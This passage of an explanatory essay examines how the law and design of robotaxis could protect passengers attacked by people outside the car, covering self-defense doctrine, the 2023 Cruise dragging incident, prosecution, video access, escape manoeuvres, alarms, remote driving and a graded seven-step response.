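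Ceballos appealed, arguing that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself and was entitled to do indirectly what he could have done directly. The Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld his conviction in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Some courts had accepted his principle, but the judges refused to adopt it in criminal law because the owner's guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. They also reasoned that a person on the spot might realize deadly force was unnecessary, whereas deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and can kill a child or a firefighter as easily as a burglar.

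The court added that Ceballos would have lost even under his own principle. Nobody was home, so the boys threatened only property, and California does not allow deadly force merely to protect property. For the same reason, the operator of an empty robotaxi could hardly justify driving at somebody to protect the vehicle. The situation is different when a passenger is under attack, because the threat is no longer only to property.

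A robotaxi also has more discretion than a spring gun, which fires when someone trips a wire. *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, part of a legal treatise, points out that such a gun can't determine who has arrived, how much force is needed, or whether a warning would be enough. A Waymo can already play a warning through its speakers and wait to see whether the person backs off. Its software can distinguish a person from a lamppost, but nobody has shown that it can reliably distinguish an attacker from someone in distress.

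*Ceballos* therefore makes a fully automatic rule risky, though it doesn't settle whether a robotaxi may use force. A rule that moved the car whenever a detector reading crossed some threshold would resemble the trap gun, because nobody would judge the particular case. A remote employee who watched the attack live and ordered the car to move would be much closer to a driver, because a jury could examine what he believed and he could change his mind if the attacker stepped back. That ability is essential because, under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3474. Danger No Longer Exists or Attacker Disabled* (2025), the right to use force ends when the danger does.

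The employee's motives would matter too. Under California's instruction on deadly force, a defender must act only because of the danger. An employee who also wanted to clear a blocked street or save the car from further damage would have a weaker defense than a driver who acted only out of terror.

### What the car and its staff know

The law is fairly lenient about mistakes. A belief can be reasonable even if it rests on false information, so an employee who acted on a passenger's convincing but false report of a gun might have a defence. A company writing a rule for thousands of cars should have to meet a higher standard.

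Suppose a fleet pushed past people 100 times a year, and only when its software estimated a 90% chance that the person was a dangerous attacker. If those estimates were accurate, about ten of those people each year would be innocent. Unlike a driver who misjudges a single emergency, the company would know in advance to expect these mistakes. This doesn't automatically make the rule wrong, since police departments also write policies on force knowing that officers will make mistakes. But the company would have to justify the policy as a whole, and arguing that each decision was reasonable would not be enough.

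A robotaxi's software may fail to locate a person's body even when nobody's motives are in doubt. This happened on October 2, 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. According to their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, the software wrongly classified the crash as an impact to the side of the car, so the car began to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and reached 7.7 mph.

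One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not recognize that she was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

The Cruise car was carrying out a safety maneuver, moving slower than many cyclists ride, when it injured her further. This suggests that creeping forward may not be a safe way for a robotaxi to escape an attacker. People who attack robotaxis climb on them, hold their bumpers and stand against their doors, so they may fall where the sensors have poor coverage. Tesla's remote staff may drive at up to 10 mph, faster than the Cruise car was going. Waymo's remote tool is limited to 2 mph, but even at that speed a car would travel 20 feet in about seven seconds.

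The Cruise case differs from a typical attack on a robotaxi. The Cruise car had just been in a violent collision that confused its tracking, whereas an attacked robotaxi is often standing still with its cameras working. A person watching the Cruise car's cameras might have seen the woman's legs. But an attacked car's cameras may be broken or covered, and then nobody should move it without another way to check around and beneath it.

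### When locked doors are enough

Force would have been hard to justify in most of the recorded attacks. The doors kept out the five men who surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's car, and the men who harassed Amina never tried to break in. Neither passenger was hurt. A driver who ran someone over in those circumstances would have had trouble showing that deadly force was necessary.

Fulop's case is closer, because his attacker was threatening to kill him and seemed close to breaking a window. A jury might find that the danger was already imminent, or that it would become imminent only when a window started to break. Watson has the strongest case, because two men were breaking the glass next to him. Someone setting fire to an occupied car or drawing a gun would create an emergency whether or not the doors were locked.

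Locked doors can delay the need for force, but they don't rule it out. By the time force is needed, an attacker may be on the hood or have an arm through a window, and any movement of the car is more likely to injure him. Reversing away earlier might have required no force. A company that waits until the glass breaks may have only dangerous options left, and a court might blame it for the delay if the car could have left safely before then.

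A company also cannot assume that the passenger could have escaped on foot. New York expects people to retreat only if they can do so with "complete personal safety", but getting out may put the passenger within the attacker's reach.

### Passengers who abuse the rule

A reader of The Autopian imagined a passenger asking Waymo, "can I please use your property as a weapon?" The worry is reasonable, because a passenger could insult a man at a crosswalk, wait for him to hit the window, and then report an attack. If the report made the car drive forward, the passenger could use the car to injure him.

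The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3472. Right to Self-Defense* (2025) denies self-defense to anyone who provokes a quarrel to create an excuse for force. The passenger might be convicted later under this rule, if someone could prove what happened, but that wouldn't protect the man in the road. An employee who honestly believed the passenger's report might not be guilty of anything. The deception could succeed because the passenger would start the trouble but the employee would decide to move the car.

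A passenger's false report can fool a human driver too, but the driver has usually heard the quarrel start, unlike a remote employee who joins the call halfway through. The employee could review the preceding minute of video, but a passenger in real danger may not have time for that. The risk of abuse is therefore a good reason never to let a passenger's report alone make the car move toward a person. It is a much weaker reason to forbid reversing along a clear road in response to a report, since a liar would gain little from that.

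The argument for giving a robotaxi the same freedom as a human driver is only partly right. It supports letting the car leave by a clear route, even if that breaks a traffic law, because leaving would require neither violence nor certainty about people's motives. It might also support using force while attackers are breaking in, if a properly trained employee who can see around the car orders it. It does not support an automatic rule for driving at people, even where a human driver in the same situation would have gone unpunished.

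### What the operator owes its passengers

Under section 2100 of California's Civil Code, a business that carries people for payment must use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. The state Supreme Court has applied this duty to amusement rides, so a robotaxi company would have trouble arguing that it doesn't apply to a taxi service. In *Lopez v. Southern California Rapid Transit District* (1985), the court held that bus companies must protect passengers from assaults by other passengers. An attack from outside the vehicle is different, but the same reasoning could apply if the company had foreseen it.

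The duty means that a carrier should take practical precautions against dangers it knows about. After the attacks of 2024 and 2025, Waymo could not plausibly deny knowing that strangers might trap its cars. The duty doesn't make a carrier responsible for every injury or give it a right to injure others.

The company could face a lawsuit whichever choice it made. The table lists the likely claims, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

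| Possible defendant | The car moves and injures someone outside | The car stays and an attacker injures the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Negligence toward the injured person | Failure to take the care that a carrier owes its passengers |
| Software developer, if a separate company | A design that moved the car unsafely | A design that offered no safe way out |
| Remote employee | A possible criminal charge for ordering the move, with self-defense as an answer | Little personal risk |
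| Attacker | Responsibility for creating the danger | Criminal charges and a claim for the passenger's injuries |

If the injured person was the attacker, the operator could defend against his claim by showing that the force was lawful. That defence would be harder to sustain against an injured bystander, especially if the company had known how often its system misjudged people. A passenger suing because the car stayed put would have to show that it had a reasonable alternative. Watson, for example, would have a stronger claim if video showed an empty road behind his car than if it showed the second man standing there.

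In practice, companies risk more by moving than by staying still. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the 2023 collision, partly because of how the company had described it to officials. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. By contrast, Waymo gave Amina a free ride after men blocked her car, and no regulator is known to have penalized an operator for leaving a passenger trapped.

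This difference encourages companies to keep cars still even when they have a clear way out. Waymo's rule may still be right, since running someone over is usually much worse than trapping a passenger for a few minutes. But a company that loses little when passengers are trapped has too little reason to look for a safer way to free them.

### Whether punishment can wait

People are generally expected to put up with minor wrongs and seek a remedy later. If someone stops an empty robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on it, the company can send somebody to remove the cone, keep the video and ask for compensation, and nobody needs to risk injury. The law allows self-defence because some harms can't be remedied later. When a passenger is about to suffer serious harm, a conviction months afterwards can't undo it.

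The riders who attacked Lien were punished. Robert Sims, the eleventh to be convicted, received three and a half years in prison, according to WABC's *Biker convicted in road rage assault on West Side Highway sentenced* (2015). Another defendant, Wojciech Braszczok, was an undercover police officer who was off duty that day. WTVR's *Ex-NYPD undercover cop gets 2 years in bikers’ attack on SUV driver* (2015) reports that he was acquitted of first-degree gang assault but convicted of lesser crimes, including assault, riot and coercion, and sentenced to two years. Both sentences came nearly two years after the beating.

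The riders in the New York case were convicted for what they did to the person in the car, but prosecutors and police have mostly treated attacks on robotaxis as damage to company property.

| Case | Passenger in the robotaxi? | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Tire slashings in San Francisco, June 2024 | None mentioned | 17 counts of vandalism |
| Walker Reed Quinn, July and August 2025 | In one of four incidents | Four counts of vandalism |
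| Attack on Watson, May 2026 | Yes | Police classified it as "malicious mischief" |
| Cone-and-egg episodes in Denver, from September 2026 | None mentioned | No charges as of early December |

Quinn is accused of caving in the windshield of an occupied Waymo at Fifth and Harrison streets. The SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts for damage above $400 and one for lesser damage after earlier vandalism convictions. None of the four counts concerned the passenger. Prosecutors alleged that he committed the offenses while on release in other felony cases, one involving damage to a Waymo. If this is true, an earlier arrest had not deterred him, and a man who "yelled incoherently" at a car may not have been thinking about the penalties.

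Identifying an attacker doesn't guarantee quick protection either. Video can help police catch someone afterwards, but a passenger needs help during the attack. In the 2024 tire-slashing case, cameras on the cars recorded all 17 incidents, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. The incidents took place over three days, and KQED reports that police arrested the defendant, Burton, for them on July 3, a week after the last one. Burton pleaded not guilty.

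Waymo has also used civil suits. In July 2024 it sued Burton and another person, whom it accused of deliberately driving into one of its cars, *Wired* reported. Such suits may recover repair costs or deter people with something to lose. They do little about defendants with no money, and any compensation goes to Waymo rather than to frightened riders.

### Crimes that need no damage

Denver prosecutors declined to charge the man with the cones and eggs because they had seen no damage, but Tangermann reports that the district attorney's office is collecting evidence of possible damage and will work with the City Attorney on a way to stop him. Stumpf reports that Waymo told *The Denver Post* it had suffered a loss because it had to take cars out of service and pay to clean them.

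The cones stop the car, so asking only about damage misses their effect. Colorado already has an offense of obstructing a highway, which doesn't require property damage. Whether it covers these episodes would depend on details such as whether the man had blocked the street or only one car in it. A small fine might be enough when the car is empty, but only if he was likely to receive it. If he valued each stunt at $50 and was penalized for one in 30, the penalty would have to exceed $1,500 to deter him.

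California doesn't appear to have a specific offense of obstructing a driverless car, but several ordinary offenses could apply. Section 647c of its Penal Code covers anyone who willfully and maliciously obstructs another person's free movement in a public place. Section 10852 of its Vehicle Code forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent, which might include deliberately covering its sensors. Unlawfully restraining a person is false imprisonment, which can be a felony if it involves violence or menace.

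These laws suit an occupied robotaxi better than a vandalism charge does. If two men hold a car in place and threaten the woman inside, they have wronged her even if they don't damage the car. A new law against obstructing robotaxis could make this clearer, but not if it protected only the vehicle and overlooked the passenger. It could also apply to a pedestrian who was slow to cross or a stranger who blocked the car to warn about a child under the wheels. Requiring proof that someone knowingly blocked the car without good reason would protect both.

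### Who controls the video

Prosecutors can't bring such charges if they don't know who the attackers were. Waymo refused to give Watson its video, saying that his request lacked a proper legal basis, according to Barmann. The police could not seek a warrant for the video either, because Waymo, which owned the damaged car, was not pressing charges.

That obstacle seems to follow from calling the attack malicious mischief, which treats it as a crime against the car and makes Waymo the only victim. But Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and feared for his life, so police could also have investigated an assault or false imprisonment, with him as the victim. FindLaw notes in discussing the Lien case that prosecutors ultimately decide whether to bring charges, not victims. Waymo's lack of interest in a broken windshield should not have decided whether anyone investigated what the men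 did to Watson.

Waymo has some reason to be careful with recordings. They show bystanders who never agreed to be filmed, and a passenger might post the video online or use it to find and confront somebody. Those concerns justify blurring faces in a passenger's copy or sending the original only to the police, but not withholding it from an investigation the passenger has asked for. Watson could probably try to get the recording by suing his unknown attackers and subpoenaing Waymo, but few people would pay a lawyer to identify someone who broke a window beside them.

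The Cruise collision gave another reason not to leave this evidence entirely to the operator. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees tried to show regulators the full video but had connection problems, and that they didn't plainly tell the regulators that the car had dragged the woman. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An operator's video may show its own mistakes as well as an attacker's crime. When a passenger reports an attack, the operator should therefore have to preserve the recording and the log of what its staff did, and give both to the police if they use a warrant or other legal process. This should apply whether or not the operator wants anyone charged for what they did to the car.

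## Ways to protect passengers without hitting anyone

Video can help convict an attacker, but during the attack the passenger needs the car to get away, or at least to keep him out until he leaves or the police arrive. Designers of much smaller robots have worked on a version of this problem for years because children like to abuse the robots.

### Robots that children torment

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues studied a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Children kept blocking its path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when this happened. Long encounters with children raised the risk, and having adults nearby lowered it. The robot combined this model with a simulation of how the people around it would walk, so it could leave before the abuse started. It headed toward people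 taller than 1.4 meters, whom it counted as adults. In a trial in the mall, children abused the robot less often when it used this method.

The robot left early and went where a parent might step in. Leaving early is the safer tactic for a robotaxi to copy, because a company can't assume that nearby adults will help. Bystanders cheered on Doug Fulop's attacker, and the crowd in Chinatown destroyed the car.

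Researchers interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused a mall robot, and most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. A dull response might discourage such children better than a dramatic one. Children hit a tortoise-shaped robot less if it pulls its head and limbs into its shell when hit and stays withdrawn for the right length of time. Withdrawing wouldn't work for a taxi, because a harasser usually wants the car to stop responding.

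In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) recorded people tormenting a car that looked driverless but had a hidden driver. The behavior ranged from playful to aggressive. They call it "griefing", a term from online games for harassing other players. Evidently, a car only has to look driverless for people to start griefing it. They also propose design principles, which they call speculative and offer mainly to start a discussion.

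### Before anyone blocks the car

Driving instructors often tell people to stop far enough behind the next car to see its rear tires, which leaves room to steer around it. A robotaxi could do the same at red lights. By simple geometry, a car with a 12-meter turning circle needs about 2 meters of clear road to swing past the vehicle ahead, plus a safety margin. The gap would help when ordinary traffic boxes a car in and a stranger comes to the window. It wouldn't stop the man in Denver, who chooses the gap himself when he pulls his Corolla in front of the Waymo. Other drivers may also cut into the space. No operator appears to have published a test of this, but a test would be easy because the software already chooses how far back to stop.

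Operators can also keep cars away from places where people repeatedly attack them. After Riley Walz's prank, Waymo used a blunt version of this by disabling rides until the next morning. But if a few incidents were enough to close a street, activists or a competitor could force robotaxis out of a neighborhood, and residents who had done nothing would lose the service. The company would also have to count incidents per ride, because a passenger on a street with 2 incidents in 2,000 rides faces ten times the risk of a passenger on a street with 10 in 100,000. Any closure should expire after a set time unless new incidents justify extending it.

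Stronger glass helps against attackers who try to break in. Most side windows are tempered glass, which crumbles when something hard hits it. Laminated glass has a plastic layer that holds the pieces together, so making a hole takes longer. But it can trap passengers after a crash or a fire. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring organization, tested six hand-held escape tools. Four shattered tempered glass, but none got through laminated glass.

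Features that let rescuers into a robotaxi could also help attackers get in. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), if the doors fail after a crash, rescuers can break a window to reach an emergency handle inside. The car can play recorded instructions for doing this, which an attacker could follow too. Zoox's cars also have an outside button that opens the doors when it glows green. Firefighters need that button, but it should not work for a stranger trying to get at a passenger.

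### Getting away

If someone blocks the front of the car, the best response is usually to leave in another direction. Waymo's cars could use the same multi-point turn they use to get away from emergency scenes. Zoox's car has identical ends and can drive off the way it came without turning around. Zoox lists this as a general feature, and no operator appears to have published a test of reversing away from an attacker.

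A conventional car backing up at 5 mph covers about 2.2 meters a second, faster than a person walks but much slower than a person runs. To get away from someone running, it therefore needs room to turn around. A Zoox, which can drive in either direction, could speed up at once, to as much as 25 mph in San Francisco under the company's 2025 plan.

People could also abuse a car's willingness to back away. Someone might step in front of a car to make it back into an alley where his friends were waiting, or step behind it to claim compensation for an injury. The car should prefer open streets, check the whole path again before each move and stop if anyone enters it. A prankster could still make cars back away for fun, but this would waste less of the passenger's time than holding the car in place would.

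Once free, the car needs somewhere to go. When Waymo still had test drivers in Arizona, it told those who felt threatened to drive to a secure place, such as a mall parking lot, and then decide whether to call 911. Bastone's *'Pull into a secure location'* counts at least 21 incidents of attacks on the cars or threats to their drivers that police heard about over two years. A robotaxi could have a button that sends it to the nearest staffed place, such as a hospital entrance or a hotel. Stephanie could have pressed such a button when the young men followed her.

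Waymo already redirected an occupied car in the San Mateo case, so this would not require a new kind of driving. Harassers might learn where the cars go, so the list of destinations should be long, and each should have people around.

Creeping forward is a worse way to free a blocked car. It might move someone who is only being stubborn, but in a typical attack it is too dangerous to push past a person, even one who is certainly hostile. It would also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes a San Francisco resident who complained that the cars "harass pedestrians in marked crosswalks by creeping up on us." A fraudster could also let the car touch him and fall over. Creeping is reasonable only to get past an object, such as a cone, after staff have checked that nobody is close.

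### Horns, lights and recorded voices

Sound and light are inexpensive and rarely injure anyone. They may be enough to move people who are playing around, and they can draw attention to a quiet attack. Waymo's remote staff can already use the horn and speakers. Zoox has recordings for several situations, including one that says the car is about to move and another that says it won't move, so people can approach. A message labeled "(Bad Actor) Keep Away" tells people that the car is recording them. A remote operator who knows the situation chooses which message to play, so the software can't play an accusatory message on its own.

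That safeguard is useful because some people who look like attackers are trying to help. InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude'* describes a man in Los Angeles who thought someone was trapped in a Waymo and shook the car to free them. A threat to call the police might have convinced him that something was badly wrong inside. A better first message would tell him that the passenger is safe and ask him to step back, with staff threatening to call the police only if someone carries on.

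Warnings could backfire. Some children torment robots for their reactions, so a car that honks and talks may be more fun to block. The evidence that warnings work is also thin. Cooper and colleagues reduced bullying with a car that honked, but the car also made the bully wait. They did not settle how such punishment would work alongside a real car's hard-coded safety features. No operator appears to have published how often a recorded warning persuades someone to leave.

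### An alarm for danger outside

The main operators all give passengers a way to ask for help, but their emergency controls do different things.

| Operator | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 911 button in the app | Calls 911 and alerts rider support, who may speak to the passenger in the car |
| Zoox | Emergency button above each row of seats | Calls Zoox's staff, who can make the car pull over or contact first responders |
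| Tesla Cybercab | Stop button between the ceiling lights | Asks the car to pull over immediately, ends the ride and calls Tesla's staff |

Passengers in Zoox, Tesla and Waymo robotaxis can ask the car to pull over without declaring an emergency. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) warns twice that its emergency button does not contact 911. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* reserves the Stop button for emergencies. Waymo has warned riders on a help page that after a call about their personal security, the car may stay where it is until the police arrive.

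Pulling over makes sense if the passenger is ill or the car is driving badly. If the danger is outside, pulling over may be what the attacker wants. For example, if a woman pressed the Cybercab's Stop button because men were chasing her, she would end her ride.

Robbers could also exploit the usual response to a collision. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, a car that detects a crash stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls the company. Tesla advises riders to get out and move to a safe area if they can do so safely. Robbers have long bumped cars from behind to get drivers to step out, so staff should look at the people around a robotaxi before telling passengers to leave it.

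Operators could add a separate alarm for passengers to use when there is danger outside the car. It would keep the doors locked, save the video, move the passenger's call ahead of routine ones, and have the software look for an escape path. The car would treat the alarm as evidence of hostility, but as with any passenger report, it would never drive toward anyone because of the alarm alone.

Some alarms would be accidental. In Evinced's *Zoox accessibility and the curb*, a blind rider found that the only Braille in the cabin was on the emergency button, which she set off while reading it with her fingertips. If one ride in 10,000 produced a false alarm, Waymo's staff would have a manageable number to check in California, about 36 a week. An on-screen question, "Is the danger inside or outside?", could catch some of them.

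A passenger under attack may not press a help button. Elliot had no time to call anyone, and Madelline phoned her sister without thinking of Waymo's support line, according to The Washington Post. The software should therefore also call for help when it detects signs of an attack.

Waymo has a commercial reason to fix this because it now advertises that women will feel safer in a driverless taxi. *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (Chemello, 2026) expresses slight unease about the campaign. Having no driver does protect passengers from bad drivers, but Amina and Stephanie needed protection from strangers outside the car.

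### Driving from a distance

A remote driver could move a car out of danger by a route the software might not plan, such as over an empty curb. Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph and Waymo's 2 mph tool might work for this, but neither company is known to have used its system to escape an attacker.

The delay makes this harder near people. Suppose the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the remote driver, Waymo's median delay for staff abroad, and the command takes as long to return. At 10 mph, the car travels 2.2 meters in that half second. If the driver needs another second to react when someone steps behind the car, it travels 6.7 meters before it begins to brake. At 2 mph, it travels 1.3 meters. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that delays vary between companies, which appear to set their own limits on how much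 delay is safe.

The employee also has to understand the scene first. Koopman told Gazetteer SF that a random call-center worker would probably take longer to do this than the passenger can safely wait. He thought a small team of crisis specialists who could take full control of the car might be a better solution, but that the industry wasn't ready to say who would be responsible for what they did.

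Remote control also creates a hacking risk. In *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, Tangermann (2026) reports Senator Markey's warning that hostile actors might seize an overseas center and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, answered that its staff give guidance and don't drive. Tesla's Lars Moravy said the controls for going, stopping and steering were in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's letter saying its own staff can drive a car remotely, unless Moravy meant that outsiders can't access the controls.

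A remote driver who could drive the car into a person could rescue passengers from more attacks, but anyone who stole that access could run people over with the whole fleet. A safer design keeps the car's own collision-avoidance layer working, caps the speed and gives an employee access to one stationary car for a few minutes. Someone who stole this access could still stop or misdirect cars but would find it much harder to hit people with them. The remote driver could then do little more than find a gap the software had missed, but that would still help a passenger whose car would not cross a double yellow line on an empty street.

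### Calling the police, or handing over the wheel

Stephanie's 911 dispatcher said police could not send a car to a moving vehicle. But a robotaxi always tracks its position and could send it to the dispatcher continuously, as Uber's app has done in some American cities since 2018. The employee on the line could also tell the dispatcher where the car would be in three minutes, and slow or reroute it to meet a patrol.

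A direct link would be easy to misuse if every alarm went straight to the police. A malicious caller could send armed officers to a stranger by reporting a gun in the car. The link would also add to the needless calls about sleeping riders that Carlson and Lung describe. This is another reason for staff to look first in all but the most urgent cases.

Giving the passenger control of the car would avoid the wait for staff, but it is probably the worst of these options. Many people take robotaxis because they are drunk, can't see well or have no license. An attacker could also threaten the passenger into driving where he wanted. Zoox's car has no steering wheel, and the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* argues that Waymo can't let passengers command its cars because they might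 order something illegal.

If the software finds two clear ways out, the screen could safely let the passenger choose between them. She might pick the busier street because she noticed that the men blocking the robotaxi had parked around the other corner. The software would still check the route, so at worst she would choose the poorer of two safe paths. No operator is known to offer this.

### After the attack

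Video is most useful if it reaches the police quickly. Stephanie didn't catch the license plate of the car that followed her, and the dispatcher asked for it afterwards. The Washington Post reports that Waymo refused her request for the footage. The company could have read the plate from the footage and sent it to the police with her complaint, without giving her video of anyone.

Delivery robots provide some evidence that this can work. In 2023, the technology outlet 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics, whose sidewalk robots carry meals in Los Angeles, had given police video of two men trying to steal one. The men were arrested and convicted. Serve pursued the case even though it had lost only some time. A company that sends police video of an attempted robot theft should do at least as much for a frightened passenger. The same cameras film everyone who walks past, so the company should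 keep only the minutes of video around an incident.

Banning accounts is easier but reaches fewer offenders. It makes sense for riders who damage cars and people who order rides to cause a jam, but most of the known attackers were outside the car and didn't need an account. To keep them away, a company would have to recognize their faces on the street, which would mean scanning everyone else's too. Bans could also punish the wrong person if companies acted on complaints without checking the video.

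The victim may need practical help before any of this. Waymo sends roadside staff in yellow vests to interrupted rides and tells passengers to check the car's screen for information about them, which is sensible because anyone can buy a vest. After an attack, staff could also send a second car to a safer spot, give the passenger a case number for the police and pay for therapy of the kind Watson sought. A few people might invent an attack to get these benefits, but the company could check their stories against the video.

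### A graded response

These measures would work better in sequence, with stronger evidence required for the riskier ones. The table shows one way to arrange them. The 10% figure comes from the earlier example, in which leaving by a clear path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone.

| Step | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop and keep the doors locked | Someone is in the way | Deployed |
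| 2. Keep room to leave and look for an escape path | Every stop with a passenger aboard | Cars already look for free space; keeping room in case of attack is only proposed |
| 3. Ask staff to look, and play a polite message | Someone lingers, comes back or touches the car, or the passenger raises an alarm | Staff and recordings deployed; an automatic request for this purpose is proposed |
| 4. Leave by the escape path | The path is clear, nobody is touching the car and the chance of hostility is above about 10% | Cars can turn around or reverse; early escape tested on a mall robot; use against attackers proposed |
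| 5. Warn the attackers and call the police | The car can't leave, and staff or the passenger report a threat | Deployed, at the discretion of staff or the passenger |
| 6. Let a trained employee steer through a gap at walking pace, with collision avoidance on | Attackers are trying to get in, and the employee can see that the gap is clear | Tesla and Waymo have tools for slow remote movement; this use is proposed |
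| 7. Go to a staffed place, save the video and help the passenger | The car is free | Rerouting and support calls deployed; the full package is proposed |

The car could skip steps if a man walked up and swung a hammer at the window. It could return to step 1 if an employee saw that the apparent attacker was looking for his phone. None of the steps allows the car to hit anyone. Whether an employee could lawfully order it to do so in an extreme case is a separate question. No operator has announced a complete system like this.

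### Two men and one passenger

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a woman down a quiet street at 1 a.m. when a man steps in front of it and stays there, so the car stops. Five seconds later, a second man pulls at the rear door. He may think the car is his ride, but the blocked path and the pull on the door together set off the detector from the earlier example, which puts the chance of an attack at about 9%. The doors stay locked, an employee receives live video, and a recorded voice says that the car is occupied.

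The woman presses the alarm for danger outside. This raises the chance to about 32%, as a passenger's call for help did in that example. The road behind is empty, and 32% is well above the 10% needed to leave by a clear path.

But the second man is still holding the door handle, and the car could drag him or run over his foot if it moved. If moving raises the chance of a serious injury from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, the estimated chance of an attack would have to be more than 50% to justify it. Moving would also break the rule in step 4 that nobody may be touching the car, so the car waits. A few seconds later, the man finds that the door won't open, lets go and steps back onto the sidewalk. The car checks behind it again and reverses in a straight line, so that its front end doesn't swing toward him. It then turns into a side street and drives to a hospital entrance while the employee stays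 on the line with the woman. The men lose nothing by this if they were only drunk and looking for their own taxi.

If a van pulls up behind the car before the second man lets go, the car can no longer back up, whether the van's driver is working with the two men or just wants to get home. Even if the employee looks at the video and becomes almost certain that this is an attack, the car is still blocked. While the doors hold, driving at the man in front would risk much more harm than it would probably prevent.

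The employee calls the police, tells the woman truthfully why the car isn't moving and warns the men that officers are coming. The employee can also use the outside speakers to ask the van's driver to back up, which would let the car leave. If the man in front comes around to help his friend with the door, the car may be able to drive forward once both are clear of its path. The employee could also look for a gap across the oncoming lane that the software has rejected because of the road markings.

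If the van belongs to the attackers and nobody moves, none of the seven steps will free the car. The woman has to wait for the police behind locked doors, and laminated windows might give her several more minutes. If the men get through the glass before the police arrive, the car could only drive her away by moving with people pressed against it.
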